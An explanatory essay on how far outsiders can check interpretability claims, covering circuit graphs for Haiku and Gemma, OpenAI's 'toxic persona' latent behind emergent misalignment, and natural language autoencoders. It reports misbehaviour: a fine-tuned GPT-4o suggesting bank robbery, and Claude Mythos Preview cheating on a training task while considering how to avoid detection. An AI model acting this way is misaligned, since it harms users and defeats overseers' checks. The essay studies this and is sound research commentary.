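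Huben's complaint about missing counts is harder to settle. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* describes a file format, based on Anthropic's, that stores each latent's examples by "quantile" and has no field for the number of activations in each quantile. If these are true quantiles, each holds the same number of activations, so a plain average over them gives the latent's true specificity without the counts. But Ameisen and colleagues seem to describe bands of equal width, in which case the average would still be misleading. Anthropic could resolve this by briefly stating which kind of band it uses.

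### How Anthropic chose the prompts and nodes

Lindsey and colleagues chose prompts where their method had revealed something interesting. They call these examples "success cases" and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and offer them only as proof that such mechanisms exist.

Once they had a prompt, though, an algorithm chose most of the latents. It estimates each node's influence on the answer and removes the weakest, which typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold. In 2024, by contrast, researchers mostly looked for latents on subjects they could name. A graph can include dull or muddled latents if they affect the answer. For example, one of the latents that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under "Michael Jordan", in a smaller research model, responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The team explicitly leave it to readers to judge whether their groups make sense, and a reader can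 open this latent's page to decide whether it belongs.

For the Haiku case studies, Lindsey and colleagues pruned the graphs a second time and tagged certain nodes to keep them from being removed. A node's presence is therefore weak evidence that it matters, so it helps to check the weights of its arrows.

Those weights allow a kind of check that the 2024 pages didn't. Ameisen and colleagues measure influence by ignoring the signs of the weights and scaling them so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the table of these scaled weights, the influence along paths of every length is

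$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Texas node gets 0.6 of its input from Dallas, and that "Austin" gets 0.5 of its input from Texas and 0.2 directly from Dallas. If there are no other paths, the influence of Dallas on "Austin" is

$$0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5$$

Of this, 0.3 passes through Texas and 0.2 through the shortcut. A reader can do the same sum on a published graph to check whether the two-step route carries more than the shortcut, instead of relying on the team's simplified diagram. The result is approximate because pruning has removed some arrows.

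It also describes only the transcoder's imitation of Haiku, and Haiku itself may work differently. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues changed latents in the real model. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They say they settled the labels and groups before measuring such effects, which makes the result more convincing. But outsiders cannot check the result or the order of events, just as they cannot check the steering results for Sonnet.

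### The same method on public models

Two months later, as Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) explains, the company released software that makes these graphs for open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, used it to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B:

1. They made a graph for the Dallas prompt and found a group of Texas latents in it.
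2. They made another for a matching prompt about Oakland and found latents for California.
3. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the activations of the Texas latents by −4 and set the California latents to ten times their original values.

After the change, Gemma's probability for "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and its probability for "Sacramento" was 30%. In a second experiment, the team suppressed latents for Spanish while Gemma was continuing a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, and Gemma switched to English.

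Anyone can try this on Neuronpedia, including with other cities, without writing code. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, points out that the site also displays Anthropic's Haiku graphs alongside the Gemma ones. The two look much alike, but visitors can enter new prompts only for the public models. Anthropic also posted some graphs for public models before its researchers had analysed them, so readers can see a few that weren't chosen for their results.

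Several groups have reimplemented the method. Researchers from five organisations report in a joint post, which opens with an essay by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, that they reproduced many of the original findings, but that the behaviours they studied in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku.

Finding a Texas step in Gemma makes a Texas step in Haiku more believable and shows that other people can get the method to work, but it doesn't show that the Haiku graph is correct. Small models are even less useful for checking Anthropic's more surprising claims, such as that Haiku picks a rhyming word before it starts writing the line. If Gemma 2 2B turned out not to plan its rhymes, Haiku could easily still do so, because it is more capable.

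### Persona latents in GPT-4o

Training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training GPT-4o on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect with bad advice on health, law, cars and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

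To find out what had changed inside the model, they took four steps:

1. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activity from the middle layer of GPT-4o.
2. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after the bad training, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen.
3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents.
4. They kept the ten that caused the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

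The strongest latent was #10, called the "toxic persona". Steering with it raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 57%, and steering models trained on bad data in the opposite direction suppressed their misbehaviour. The rise in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activation rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still passed the 44-prompt test.

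The steering results from Wang and colleagues are far better causal evidence than Anthropic's handful of steered conversations with Claude 3 Sonnet, because they include rates and show an effect in both directions. The other candidate latents also serve as a rough control. If increasing the activation of almost any latent made GPT-4o malicious, the weakest of the ten finalists should have scored well above its actual 6%.

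Outsiders can inspect very little of this. For each of the ten latents, the paper gives a short label and a list of output tokens. For the four strongest, it also shows top activating examples drawn from public web text and public chats. OpenAI's announcement, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), prints three examples for one latent. It mentions no browser and no release of the autoencoder or code, and suggests that researchers may find another group's open-weight models helpful. The latents' numbers can't be used to look them up, because "#10" is the latent's rank in step 2.

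OpenAI was more open about the training data. Wang and colleagues include an appendix with examples from the bad-advice dataset and the prompts used to produce it. Outsiders can therefore test the behavioural half of the claim by checking whether training on bad advice has the same effect on other models.

The three examples in the announcement are a wartime transcript of German airmen laughing about firing on a crowd, a piece of fan fiction about someone scheming to marry Harry Potter, and a character boasting about a system for seducing women. OpenAI's description, quotes from "morally questionable" characters, fits all three, but it would also fit a large share of fiction. The announcement includes no weaker or random activations, so readers can't tell whether the latent also responds to pleasant characters or to quotation in general.

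The paper also uses a different name for the latent, "toxic persona", than the announcement, which calls it "misaligned persona". The announcement's name sounds much more like a fact about AI, but none of the three snippets involves an AI. The steering results support that name better than the snippets do. So does a footnote in which OpenAI reports that, in the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, the latent is most active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play an abnormal character.

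A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looks at the latent whose activation fell the most. Steering with it brought misaligned answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. GPT-5 labelled the web pages that activate it most as "instructional explanatory content", while the researchers thought they resembled ChatGPT's usual tone. Only someone who can see the pages can choose between these two quite different readings.

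### Similar latents in open-weight models

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* extends OpenAI's idea to models whose weights are public and reports latents of the same kind. Andy Arditi's accompanying release on Neuronpedia includes an autoencoder with 131,072 latents for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These include latents unrelated to misaligned personas, such as latent 100127, which is labeled "city and state names". Each page identifies the autoencoder's weights, so a reader who doubts a label can test it by running new text or steering the model.

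This supports OpenAI's general explanation, that models learn various characters from their training text and that narrow bad training strengthens the nasty ones. The explanation would be much less plausible if it worked only in GPT-4o. But how much should the Llama result raise anyone's confidence in OpenAI's account of GPT-4o? Suppose a reader starts out 60% confident in it. If the account is right, the chance of finding a similar latent in Llama might be 80%. If it's wrong, the chance might still be 50%, because any model trained on the web has read about plenty of villains. The reader's confidence should then become

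$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.71$$

That increase is useful but modest. It would be larger if the Llama latent also controlled misbehaviour after bad training, because a latent that only detects villains would be unlikely to do that.

The Llama result still doesn't rule out mistakes specific to latent #10. The latents in Llama would look the same even if OpenAI's label fit only the latent's strongest activations, or if the steering code had a bug.

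"Similar" also has a looser meaning here than for two autoencoders trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose's method of comparing the angle between directions doesn't work between GPT-4o and Llama, because the numbers in the two models' activity don't correspond. Researchers can compare the latents' labels and the effects of steering, but many different latents could match on both.

A stricter test would compare the activations themselves, as Bricken and colleagues did with two copies of their small model. OpenAI could publish the activations of latent #10 on a few thousand of the public chats it has already used, without releasing any weights. Anyone could then run the same chats through Llama and look for the latent whose activations correlate most with those of latent #10.

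### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's researchers still use pages of snippets. In 2026 three of them, Goel, Kauvar and Turner, described top activating examples as the standard way to work out what a latent represents. But the company's most striking recent claims are based on a method that has no latents to browse.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe its own internal activity in English. As in other autoencoders, a second part then tries to rebuild the activity, here from the description alone. This method produces a passage of text for each token, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of active latents.

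Anthropic reports using this method on two of its own models. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the explanations indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. The explanations also helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages. The paper presents its audit findings as case studies, which the team reports corroborating with independent methods.

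Neuronpedia's interactive page, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), covers only public models. Visitors can choose between one layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama and one layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. They can open ready-made demonstrations or start their own chat, then read explanations for individual tokens. Anthropic also released the training code and the autoencoders for open models. With Haiku, by contrast, outsiders could explore a fixed set of graphs from the private model.

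Other recent releases also leave out the companies' commercial models. Neuronpedia has a visualizer for a weight-sparse research model from OpenAI, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 covers the open Gemma models, not Gemini.

The new page is, however, better for testing the method than anything from 2024, because visitors can set up tests in which they know the answer, similar to the page's secret-word demonstration. They could tell Llama to keep the word "otter" in mind while discussing tax law, and count how often the explanations mention otters. Repeating the chat without the instruction would show how often otters come up anyway. Running both versions with enough different words would give estimates of the method's sensitivity and false alarm rate.

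Outsiders can't do such a test on Mythos Preview, because they can't run the autoencoder on it. The explanation is also harder for them to question than a latent's label was. Readers of a 2024 page could compare a label such as "Treacherous turns" with its snippets, but an explanation that Claude was thinking about avoiding detection comes with no snippets, and the activity it describes is private.
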